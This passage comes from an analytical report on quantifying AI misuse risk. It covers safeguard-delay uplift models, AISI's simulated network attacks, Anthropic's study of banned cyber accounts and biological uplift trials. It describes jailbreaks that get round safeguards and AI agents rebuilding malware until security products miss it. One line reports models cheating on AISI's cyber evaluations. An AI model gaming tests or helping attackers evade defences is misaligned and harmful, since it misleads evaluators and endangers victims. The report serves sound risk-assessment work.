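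p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Q is the number of harmful requests a person makes per day. Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days to the time the person needs to make the same progress. They reduce harm because some people give up before reaching that point.

In the following invented example, getting round the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work, so everything takes twice as long.

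| Time people will spend | Share of people | Success without the assistant | Success with it unguarded | Success with it guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 60 days | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 120 days | 20% | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| Average | | 1.1% | 5.8% | 2.05% |

The unguarded assistant adds 4.7 percentage points to the average chance of success, and the guarded one adds 0.95. By doubling the time an attacker needs, the safeguards remove about four-fifths of the added harm, even though a patient attacker can still get every answer. Measuring only whether testers eventually broke the safeguards would miss this benefit.

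Experts supply six of the seven inputs, and only E(r) comes mainly from measurement. The experts judge the number of attempts, the damage, the time people will spend and the chance of success without the assistant, and they use capability tests to help estimate p₁(t) and Q. Usage data could improve several of these estimates. Confirmed misuse, corrected for the detection rate, would give a count of attempts. Flagged conversations would show how many requests people make a day, how long they continue, and whether the red team's requests resemble real ones. Flagged conversations would be a poor guide to E(r), because people who evade the safeguards easily are the least likely to appear in the records.

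Some of the risk model's assumptions could lead it to understate risk. It uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, so it leaves out anyone who tries only because the assistant exists. This omission could matter a great deal, since nearly half of the added risk in Righetti's scenario came from an assumed rise in willingness. The formulas also assume that people make the same requests however long the safeguards delay them. With a long enough delay, p₂(t) falls below p₀(t), and the assistant seems to reduce harm by wasting attackers' time. A real attacker would probably give up on it and use other methods, so a cautious assessor should never let p₂(t) fall below p₀(t).

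The risk can change after release, when many more people start looking for ways around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps testing and promises to respond within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed a set limit. They simulated what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the assistant to answer any request. Because misuse attempts in the simulation took a long time, the yearly risk passed the limit only after three months, leaving time to fix the safeguards or restrict access. That delay depends on example settings, and the paper gives no estimate for any real assistant. It calls its uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

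AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the method's purpose as setting safeguard-test thresholds that developers can use in release decisions. The method suits slow, difficult projects. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to apply when someone can cause significant harm with few requests, or so quickly that a developer can't respond in time. Many ordinary crimes are like this, and for those the simpler identity for added harm is easier to use.

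### An invented example: break-ins at small firms

Suppose a developer wants to know how many extra break-ins by low-skilled attackers its hosted model causes at small firms each year. In an uplift trial, 30% of participants broke into a practice network with the model and 10% without it. All figures in this example are invented.

An assessor using only the test would have to guess how many people want to attempt break-ins. If 50,000 people each made two attempts a year, the 20-point difference would mean 20,000 added break-ins a year. The developer's records suggest a much smaller number, because investigators confirmed only 400 malicious accounts and 12 victims.

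The combined estimate uses the records for the number of attempts and the trial for the model's effect on each one.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the count for missed accounts | 400 ÷ 40% detection rate | 1,000 accounts |
| Convert accounts to attempts | 1,000 × 2 | 2,000 attempts |
| Adjust the trial result to real conditions | 20 points × 50% | 10 points |
| Calculate the effect if nobody had a substitute | 2,000 × 10% | 200 break-ins |
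| Keep only the actors without a substitute | 200 × 50% | 100 added break-ins a year |

The 400 accounts are confirmed cases, so the developer has already removed false alarms. Only half of the trial's effect carries over, because real firms have defences that the practice network lacked and the public service refuses some requests. The last step assumes that the other half of the actors would have done equally well with another model.

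The result is 200 times smaller than the estimate from the test alone. The number of attempts accounts for a factor of 50, and the two halvings account for the other factor of four. If all 50,000 willing people were using the model, with one account each, the developer would be catching only 0.8% of them. A developer that claims a detection rate of 40% should therefore be able to explain how it measured that rate. There may still be 50,000 willing people, since many of them may never act or may use something else.

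The 12 victims also don't amount to 12 added break-ins. Under the same assumptions, the 2,000 attempts lead to 300 break-ins, of which the model added 100. At that rate, only about four of the 12 would be due to the model.

Three of the inputs are especially uncertain. Suppose the detection rate is between 20% and 60%, the carry-over between 25% and 75%, and the share of actors with no substitute between 30% and 70%. The estimate is then 20 added break-ins a year with the highest detection rate and the lowest values of the other two inputs, and 420 with the lowest detection rate and the highest values of the other two.

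This range is too wide because it assumes that all three inputs are at their extremes at once. If the inputs are independent and each has a 5% chance of lying beyond the end of its range that raises the estimate, there is a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three do. Usually, an input that is better than expected partly offsets one that is worse. Combining the three ranges on that basis gives a 90% range of roughly 40 to 240.

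The calculation would be wrong if errors in the inputs were correlated. For example, the actors whom monitoring misses may also be better at getting past real defences. A low detection rate would then tend to occur with a high carry-over, and the true range would be wider than 40 to 240. A simulation can allow for this, but the analyst has to decide how strongly the inputs are linked.

Stacking the extremes is still useful as a rough check on a claim of safety. If even 420 break-ins a year would be acceptable, the developer doesn't need a narrower estimate. But presenting 20 to 420 as the likely range makes the evidence seem weaker than it is.

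### Checking the sources against each other

The estimate of 100 barely depends on the 12 confirmed victims, so they can serve as a check on it. If half of the test performance carries over, an attempt with the model succeeds 15% of the time. The 400 accounts the developer caught would have made 800 attempts, of which about 120 should have succeeded. The 12 confirmed victims fit that prediction if investigators can confirm only about a tenth of successful break-ins.

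If they can confirm a quarter, the records should contain about 30 victims. The probability of seeing 12 or fewer by chance would then be well under one in a thousand, so some other assumption must be wrong. At a confirmation rate of 25%, 12 victims means 48 break-ins, or 6% of the 800 attempts instead of 15%. Reducing the model's effect by the same proportion lowers the estimate from 100 to 40. Because 12 is a small count, sampling error alone gives the revised estimate a range of about 20 to 70.

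If investigators can confirm only a tenth of break-ins, they should have found 12 victims. They did, so the estimate of 100 stands.

The revision to 40 also assumes that the accounts the developer missed were no more successful than those it caught. This would be false if early bans cut the caught accounts' attacks short. Suppose the bans explain why the caught accounts managed only 48 break-ins, and the 600 missed accounts succeeded at the expected rate. The caught accounts would then add 16 break-ins and the missed ones 60, for a total of 76. The dates of the bans should help to settle this. If most bans came after the actor had finished attacking, they can't explain the low number of break-ins.

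In a larger risk model, an assessor can do this kind of check with a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities so that evidence about one changes the estimates of others. In the example, entering the 12 victims would lower both the estimated success rate and the estimated confirmation rate, and the one that was less certain would change more. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites successful uses of such networks in other areas of risk management but notes important limitations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* represents its attack scenarios as Bayesian networks and examines how much each factor contributes to the overall uncertainty.

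To choose what to measure next, the developer can see how far each unknown moves the estimate while the others keep their central values.

| Unknown | Range | Added break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% to 20% | 67 to 200 |
| Carry-over from the trial | 25% to 75% | 50 to 150 |
| Actors with no substitute | 30% to 70% | 60 to 140 |
| Break-ins that investigators can confirm | 25% to 10% | 40 to 100 |

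The detection rate has the largest effect, but the developer should probably start with the confirmation rate, which is easy to measure because the flagged conversations often name the firms that the attackers chose. If the developer contacted 100 of those firms at random, about 15 should report a break-in under the original assumptions, compared with about 6 under the lower success rate. Some firms won't know or won't say, so the count would be a minimum. With a better figure for real success, the developer would no longer have to guess how much of the trial's performance carries over to real attacks.

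The developer would learn nothing from that survey about the accounts that monitoring missed. It needs the detection rate to account for those, and it can estimate that rate from victims' records, as in the invoice example.

Whether to repeat the uplift trial depends on how large it was. With 1,000 people in each group, sampling error would vary the estimate only between about 83 and 117, so the money would be better spent elsewhere. With 50 in each group, sampling error would vary it between about 24 and 176, a wider range than any unknown in the table produces.

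### When to use words instead of a number

The developer needs only enough precision to make its decision. If it would tighten its safeguards for anything above 10 added break-ins a year, it can act now, because even the stacked minimum is 20. If its limit is 75, estimates of 40 and 100 would lead to different decisions, so contacting the firms is worth the effort.

A reasoned verbal judgement is better when the total depends mainly on one guess that nobody can narrow with reasonable effort. For example, Righetti's 90% range for willingness to start an epidemic is 0.003 to 0.3 per million STEM graduates a year, a hundredfold range. Past cases are too few to narrow it much, although governments may have better private information. Righetti also notes that experts have reached vastly different conclusions about terrorism even with similar risk models, as Bunn and Mueller did on nuclear attacks.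 An exact figure for expected deaths can hide this disagreement, particularly once other people quote it without its range.

Words are also better than numbers when the evidence supports only a comparison. Tests may show that one model helps novices more than another does, without showing how often anyone would succeed with either. If the developer only needs to decide which cases to investigate first, ranking them may be enough, for instance with the additive actor score described under cyberattacks.

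A judgement expressed in words still has to be specific, because one reader may take "low risk" to mean one chance in a hundred and another may take it to mean one in a million. The assessor should name the actor, the path to harm and the bottleneck, and say whether the model eases that bottleneck. They should also explain which evidence points towards more harm, which points towards less, and what finding would change the conclusion. They can often add a rough bound, such as "probably less than one attack in ten years", even when a central estimate would be little more than a guess.

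Righetti recommends using numbers and qualitative reasoning together, an approach other writers on terrorism call "semi-quantitative". The assessor can give every factor a value and a range, use these to find which factors matter most, and then state the conclusion in words. The table of factors should accompany the conclusion, so that a reader who disagrees with a value can change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

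## Cyberattacks: what tests and records show together

Assessors of cyberattacks can use both test results from simulated attacks on whole company networks and detailed records of hundreds of banned accounts. But the strongest test results come from models that have not appeared in the published cases, and the tests focus on steps that few of the banned users sought help with. Multiplying a success rate from the tests by a count from the records would therefore give a misleading estimate.

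### Simulated network attacks

AISI's main network test in early 2026 was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. The model has to steal passwords, move between computers and work out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

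No model had finished the attack before April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview then succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%, so the real difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview may be smaller than the difference in their scores.

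The Last Ones has no active defenders, security tools or penalties for setting off alarms. A real attacker would also have to get into the network first. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access.

Partial results also need careful interpretation. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for misuse, because a human attacker could do the planning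 and leave the individual steps to the model.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which AISI and the security company SpecterOps designed with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the results, which AISI published on 1 December 2026. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and security software on its computers. Nobody planted an attack route in it. AISI gave each model only the goal of taking administrative control of the research section.

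OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under the same conditions is above 78%. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

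The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also gives the time as just over five hours, but that was the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. These prices would not deter a serious criminal. One extortionist in Anthropic's September 2026 report wanted at least $1.5 million for a single victim's data. Even if only one run in a thousand led to such a payment, the computing for each payment would cost $168,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price.

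The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI had disabled their safeguards.
- The security software worked automatically, and no person or AI system responded to its alarms.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network had no cloud services, although most organisations rely on them.
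- A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the computers that face the internet.

The setup mistake meant that Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, measured what a model can do once someone is inside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test models starting from both inside and outside the network.

AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. That is true of what the models can do on that network, but the same results could overstate how well they would do against a company whose security staff are watching. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could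 break into some share of British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he noted the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders in the test is therefore a much stronger objection to applying the results to a bank with a round-the-clock security team than to a small firm with no security staff.

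A separate test suggests that progress has been slower in avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required avoiding detection, the rates were 52% and 51%. The same two models had scored 100% and zero on Zero Energy, so the apparent size of the advance depends heavily on the test. If detection usually stops attackers at a well-defended company, the newer model may add little there.

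Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets, although AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. The word has no fixed meaning, but OpenAI uses it in defining its Critical category. A model falls into that category if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy result seems close to this condition, while Irregular's result suggests that the model does not meet it. An assessor should list the defences that were running, since the label does not identify them.

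Models may also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read what the model did in a successful run before treating that success as evidence about real networks.

### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published study of usage records on cyberattacks is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study selected accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques, so the sample is not random and provides no direct evidence about banned accounts that left little detail or attackers whom Anthropic never caught.

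For each account, the study summarized what the user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, or purposes, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. The study's 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Most observations probably record that one technique appeared in one account, rather than a separate attack, because there were about 16.7 observations per account and the median account used 16 different techniques. If so, someone who attacked fifty firms in the same way would add no more to the total than someone who attacked one.

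| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any technique for avoiding detection or disabling defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement, or getting from one computer in a network to others | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Only 54 accounts used the model for lateral movement. Techniques aimed at cloud services, or at the directory systems that control logins across a company, were also uncommon.

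The figure for lateral movement may be low partly because it is harder for Anthropic to recognise. A request for malware is often plainly malicious, whereas logging in to another server with a stolen password looks much like ordinary administration. The figure also doesn't measure harm. Those 54 accounts could have done more damage than the 560 that developed malware, many of which may never have used it on anyone.

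The number of techniques was a poor guide to an attacker's skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled. A wide range of techniques suggested an experienced or well-funded group before capable models existed, but now it may only mean that the user asked a model for many kinds of help.

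### A score for ranking cases

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score has three parts: the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. The total places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

They add the parts because multiplying them would make the score zero whenever one part was zero. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user accidentally creates a working attack program that can spread by itself. Suppose each part ran from 0 to 30 and this user scored 0 for threat, 25 for contribution and 25 for impact. The sum would be 50, but the product would be zero, so investigators relying on the product might never look at a case that exposed a serious gap in the safeguards.

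Their other example is a criminal who has finished a piece of malware but has no known victim, so the impact is unknown rather than zero. An assessor estimating harm could still multiply, using an estimated probability that the criminal will use the malware. The additive score doesn't require this estimate, which suits investigators who need to decide quickly which accounts to examine first.

The drawback is that the score is not a probability or an amount of harm, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that scores 80 is more concerning than one that scores 40, but not necessarily twice as likely to succeed or twice as damaging. An assessor therefore can't put the score into the identity for added harm, or add up the scores of all 832 accounts to measure the total threat.

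The score also makes one of the study's findings harder to interpret. Accounts that used the model for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. But lateral movement is among the activities they weight most heavily in the score, which suggests that the weighting produces part of the difference. They checked for this kind of circularity with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking of the accounts barely changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.96). A similar check for lateral movement would rescore the accounts without counting the techniques they used.

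### Whether attackers became more dangerous

The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. With several hundred accounts, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It could still come from a change in which accounts Anthropic caught or selected, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed.

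In the first period, about half as many accounts scored medium or higher as scored low. In the second, about 1.3 times as many did. If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, a higher-risk attacker's chance of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk attacker's, would have had to rise to about 2.5 times its earlier level. That is a large change for one year, though not impossible for a company that was improving its monitoring and choosing accounts for their detail. If the relative chance rose by only 50%, the true share of higher-risk attackers would have gone from 33% to about 46%. Better detection could therefore explain much of the increase, but part of it could still be real.

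Grouping scores into tiers can also make a modest change look large. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about 6 points in the average would increase the share above the cutoff from 33% to 56%. The average scores for the two periods would be more informative than the shares in each tier.

Changes in the techniques attackers used give some support that doesn't depend on the score. Use of the model to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Development of malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes fit a move from preparation to live operations, but Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle", and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. The evidence is better for a moderate shift towards work inside networks than for a near-doubling of dangerous attackers.

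The study also claims that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Its sample was chosen for detail, so it can show how the mix of attackers changed but not how many there were.

Anthropic developed the model, caught the users, selected the accounts and scored them, partly with its own classifiers. This gives its staff information that no outsider has, but it means one mistaken assumption could affect every stage. Knowing the date of a case might influence a scorer who expects attacks to be getting worse. Anthropic could test for this by removing the dates from a random sample of cases and asking outside investigators to rescore them.

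### Three campaigns

Case investigations show what a high score can mean in practice. The table covers the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 and two cases from its September 2026 report. GTG ("Generative Threat Group") is Anthropic's label for an actor it has caught misusing AI.

| | What the model did | What people did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage group | Explored networks, exploited flaws, moved between systems and extracted data | Built the attack system around Claude Code and gave input at a few key moments | Break-ins at government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries |
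| GTG-20006, suspected Russian espionage | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, and sorted stolen data | Made each targeting decision and revised the instructions for automated work | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations, and of drone technology |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, criminals | Searched for exposed passwords and keys, explored victims' systems and wrote programs to copy data | Set general goals, then sold the data or demanded payment | Theft of more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |

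GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but a count of its techniques would not have singled it out. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, similar to dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group connected the steps. It linked Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools so that the model could run a command, interpret the result and choose the next action. MITRE's catalogue of techniques has no entry for this kind of coordination.

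GTG-20006 kept more control over its operations, but the harm was also serious. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Groups like this wrote their own malware long before they had AI, so the model probably helped mainly by shortening the delay after each detection. Anthropic argues that an attacker could now, at least in theory, replace its tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

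The ShinyHunters affiliates relied more on volume. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic had different kinds of evidence for the harm in these cases. Its investigators report that the criminals took data from the technology provider. At an airline, the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but that access alone doesn't show that they copied them all. At an energy company, the attackers claimed they could control the charging of electric cars at customers' homes. An assessor should record these separately as theft, access and an attacker's claim. Anthropic's account gives no figure for financial loss in any of the three cases in the table, so they help little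 in estimating the damage factor in the identity. The cases also don't establish the no-AI baseline, which is probably much higher for an established espionage service than for an opportunistic criminal.

### Google's threat reports

Google's reports describe a similar change over 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware in the last quarter of 2025. In May, it described a shift from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. Its September report is titled *From Prompting to Autonomy*.

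The May report also included a new kind of case, in which Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw, that it believed someone had developed with AI. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* explains that a criminal planned to use it against many targets to get round two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. Google may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit first. The case is good evidence that a criminal had the exploit and meant to use it widely, but weaker evidence about damage, since the attack may never have reached its intended victims. AI's part in developing the exploit is Google's judgement.

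Anthropic and Google both found AI used in malware development, and both found China-linked or Chinese-speaking groups using it to look for software flaws. This agreement is useful because the two companies find cases in different ways. Anthropic starts mainly from accounts on its own service. Google's May report drew on Gemini, wider research and the work of Mandiant, its incident response business, which investigates break-ins for victims.

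However, both companies publish selected cases, and both were probably getting better at recognising AI in attacks over the same period. Their agreement makes it more likely that attackers are giving AI a larger role in their operations, but neither company reports the total number of attacks, which is needed to calculate how common this is.

### Where the tests matched real use

The Last Ones tests whether a model can connect many steps into one attack. Attackers later began to use AI this way, an important change that distinguished GTG-1002. A set of separate hacking questions, like those in the February 2025 benchmark by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, could not have measured this ability.

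A model could be dangerous without being able to finish The Last Ones. GTG-1002 used a model to break into government targets in 2025, months before AISI saw any model complete the simulation. A person using a model could choose a weaker target or step in when the model got stuck, but AISI's test allowed neither. As a proxy task for the upper-bound argument, the full simulation therefore requires more of a model than such a person does.

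The tests and the records also emphasise different parts of an attack.

| Part of the attack | AISI's simulated networks | Published records |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Models effectively start inside | Phishing and large-scale searches for exposed passwords |
| Avoiding detection | No penalty in The Last Ones, and no response to alarms in Zero Energy | 84.4% of the accounts in Anthropic's study |
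| Moving through the network | A central part of the test | 6.5% of those accounts |
| Attacking many victims | One network in each run | Single operators handling dozens of victims in parallel |
| Making money | Not tested | Mostly left to people |

AISI's network tests did not cover the steps for which the typical banned account used a model. They would not reveal that a model was excellent at disguising malware or searching millions of apps for passwords if it was mediocre inside a network. Irregular's detection tasks come closer to testing the disguising of malware, but they involve avoiding detection during a live attack, whereas GTG-20006 checked its malware against security products and revised it before use.

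The tests' choice of attack steps looks better for the most dangerous accounts. GTG-1002 and both September cases involved work inside victims' networks, and the account study suggests that this kind of use was increasing. Testing techniques that few attackers use today can give useful warning if many will use them next year, so it would be a mistake to drop the network tests because only 6.5% of the accounts used lateral movement.

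As models approach a perfect score on the middle of an attack, the steps before and after it matter more. Suppose an attacker gets into one network in ten, and defenders stop half of the intrusions that follow. If a model completes the middle of the attack 60% of the time, 3% of attacks succeed overall. Completing it every time would raise that to 5%, the most that progress on those steps can achieve. If the model also doubled the chance of getting in, the rate would be 10%. An assessor would therefore now learn more from tests of entry and of evasion against responsive defenders than from a test on another undefended network. Those tests should also include people working with the model, since AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

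### No reported cyber cases on Anthropic's most capable models

All the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, but restricted access, strong safeguards, a short period of use and missed cases could all have contributed to that result.

The records can't yet confirm or contradict the most striking test results. Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones without facing effective resistance, while the attackers in the September cases used other models. An assessor who combined the two would be describing attacks that nobody has observed. Similarly, Anthropic's records don't cover how attackers have used OpenAI's Astra models.

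The cases also show that attackers didn't need the strongest models to cause serious harm. The best model outside the Mythos class that AISI had tested by April averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. Some of the September cases may have involved later and stronger Opus models, but GTG-1002 could not have involved them. A developer that reserves its best monitoring for its most capable model could therefore miss much of the harm.

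The failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model, described earlier, showed that attackers can be interested in better models even when there are no cases of misuse. If the safeguards on Mythos and Fable are working, removing them on the grounds that nobody has misused those models would be a serious error.

The restriction may not keep these capabilities from attackers for long. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the leading ones by four to six months, and expects open models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Finding no cases in developers' logs will then be much less informative.

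News reports of some recent AI-assisted attacks don't identify the model or the steps it carried out. The Jakarta Post reports such attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget describes an AI-powered attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. To estimate what AI added to these attacks, investigators would have to recover the attackers' instructions to the model or match the times of their commands with a model developer's logs.

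## Biological weapons: assessing a rare harm with few observed cases

Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic notes in its February 2026 risk report that casualties have so far been limited. An assessor therefore has few past attacks to estimate a rate from, and waiting for more would take too long. At Righetti's central values, individuals and small groups would carry out about 0.008 biological attacks a year today and 0.057 with the assumed AI help. The chance of a decade without an attack would be 92% at the first rate and 57% at the second, so an assessor who saw no attacks in ten years could hardly tell whether the rate had risen sevenfold.

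Usage records have a similar weakness, because a search that finds nothing may have missed the one competent group that matters. The assessment therefore depends mainly on tests of what models can do and on evidence that safeguards work. Anthropic concentrates on biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It expects that chemical weapons could cause catastrophic harm only through many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to notice.

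### Two trials with different answers

In Anthropic's planning trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25% on average. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, and those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much. Anthropic had set the threshold for its stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, at 2.8 times the control group's score.

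With the controls at 25%, the threshold corresponds to a score of 70%. Anthropic gives Opus 4's score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, a range that includes 70%, so the trial could not show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger protections. Sonnet 4's range, 31% to 53%, is below the threshold, and that model kept the basic protections, called ASL-2. The February report doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error for the control group, so the uncertainty in both ratios is larger than these ranges suggest.

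The ratio of 2.53 compares scores for written plans, not chances of success. Every participant, including those who used Opus 4, made critical failures. If any one of those failures would have stopped a real attempt, a plan that scored 63% would have failed, as would one that scored 25%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Each was randomly assigned either AI models of the time or only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the whole sequence, which was the study's main outcome.

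With so few successes, the true effect could be anywhere between cutting the completion rate to about a fifth and nearly tripling it. Even so, the trial makes a gain of more than about seven percentage points unlikely. Righetti's scenario assumed a gain of ten points among science graduates, so the trial is some evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached that level, though the participants and the time allowed were different.

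The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was 69% against 55%. An analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even some harm to performance. Even a small gain could add up over several steps, though. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three successive steps, it would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely.

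The two trials' results are compatible because they measured different parts of the path to harm. A model can be very good at finding and organising information for a written plan and still not give a beginner the practical skill to carry it out. The planning trial also gave partial credit for incomplete plans, whereas the laboratory trial's main outcome counted only complete sequences.

A model can add to the overall risk even when tests show no clear gain in the laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people could make a workable plan without a model and 25% with one, and that 6% of those with a workable plan would succeed in the laboratory with or without the model. The chance of completing both steps would rise from 0.6% to 1.5%, a factor of 2.5.

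The laboratory trial is reassuring only to the extent that a lack of practical skill limits real attackers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone, which a trial lasting a few weeks might not capture. But it involved chemistry, not biology, and a single success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

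Both trials are also old for this field. Neither included a model released in 2026, and the February risk report uses Opus 4's result even though it is mainly about the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it needs to decide which level of protection to apply. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it leaves the company without a measurement of how much its best model would help someone if the safeguards failed.

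### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

The February report gives this rating to the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to make known chemical or biological weapons. Its argument has two parts, one for models with basic protections and one for models with stronger ones. The table shows the capability evidence that separates them.

| Test | Models with stronger protections | Models with basic protections | For comparison |
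|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to controls | 2.53 times (Opus 4) | 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) | Threshold of 2.8 times |
| First long virology task | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | Threshold of 0.8 |
| Second long virology task | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) | Threshold of 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) | 39.7% (Sonnet 3.7) | Human experts, 22.1% |

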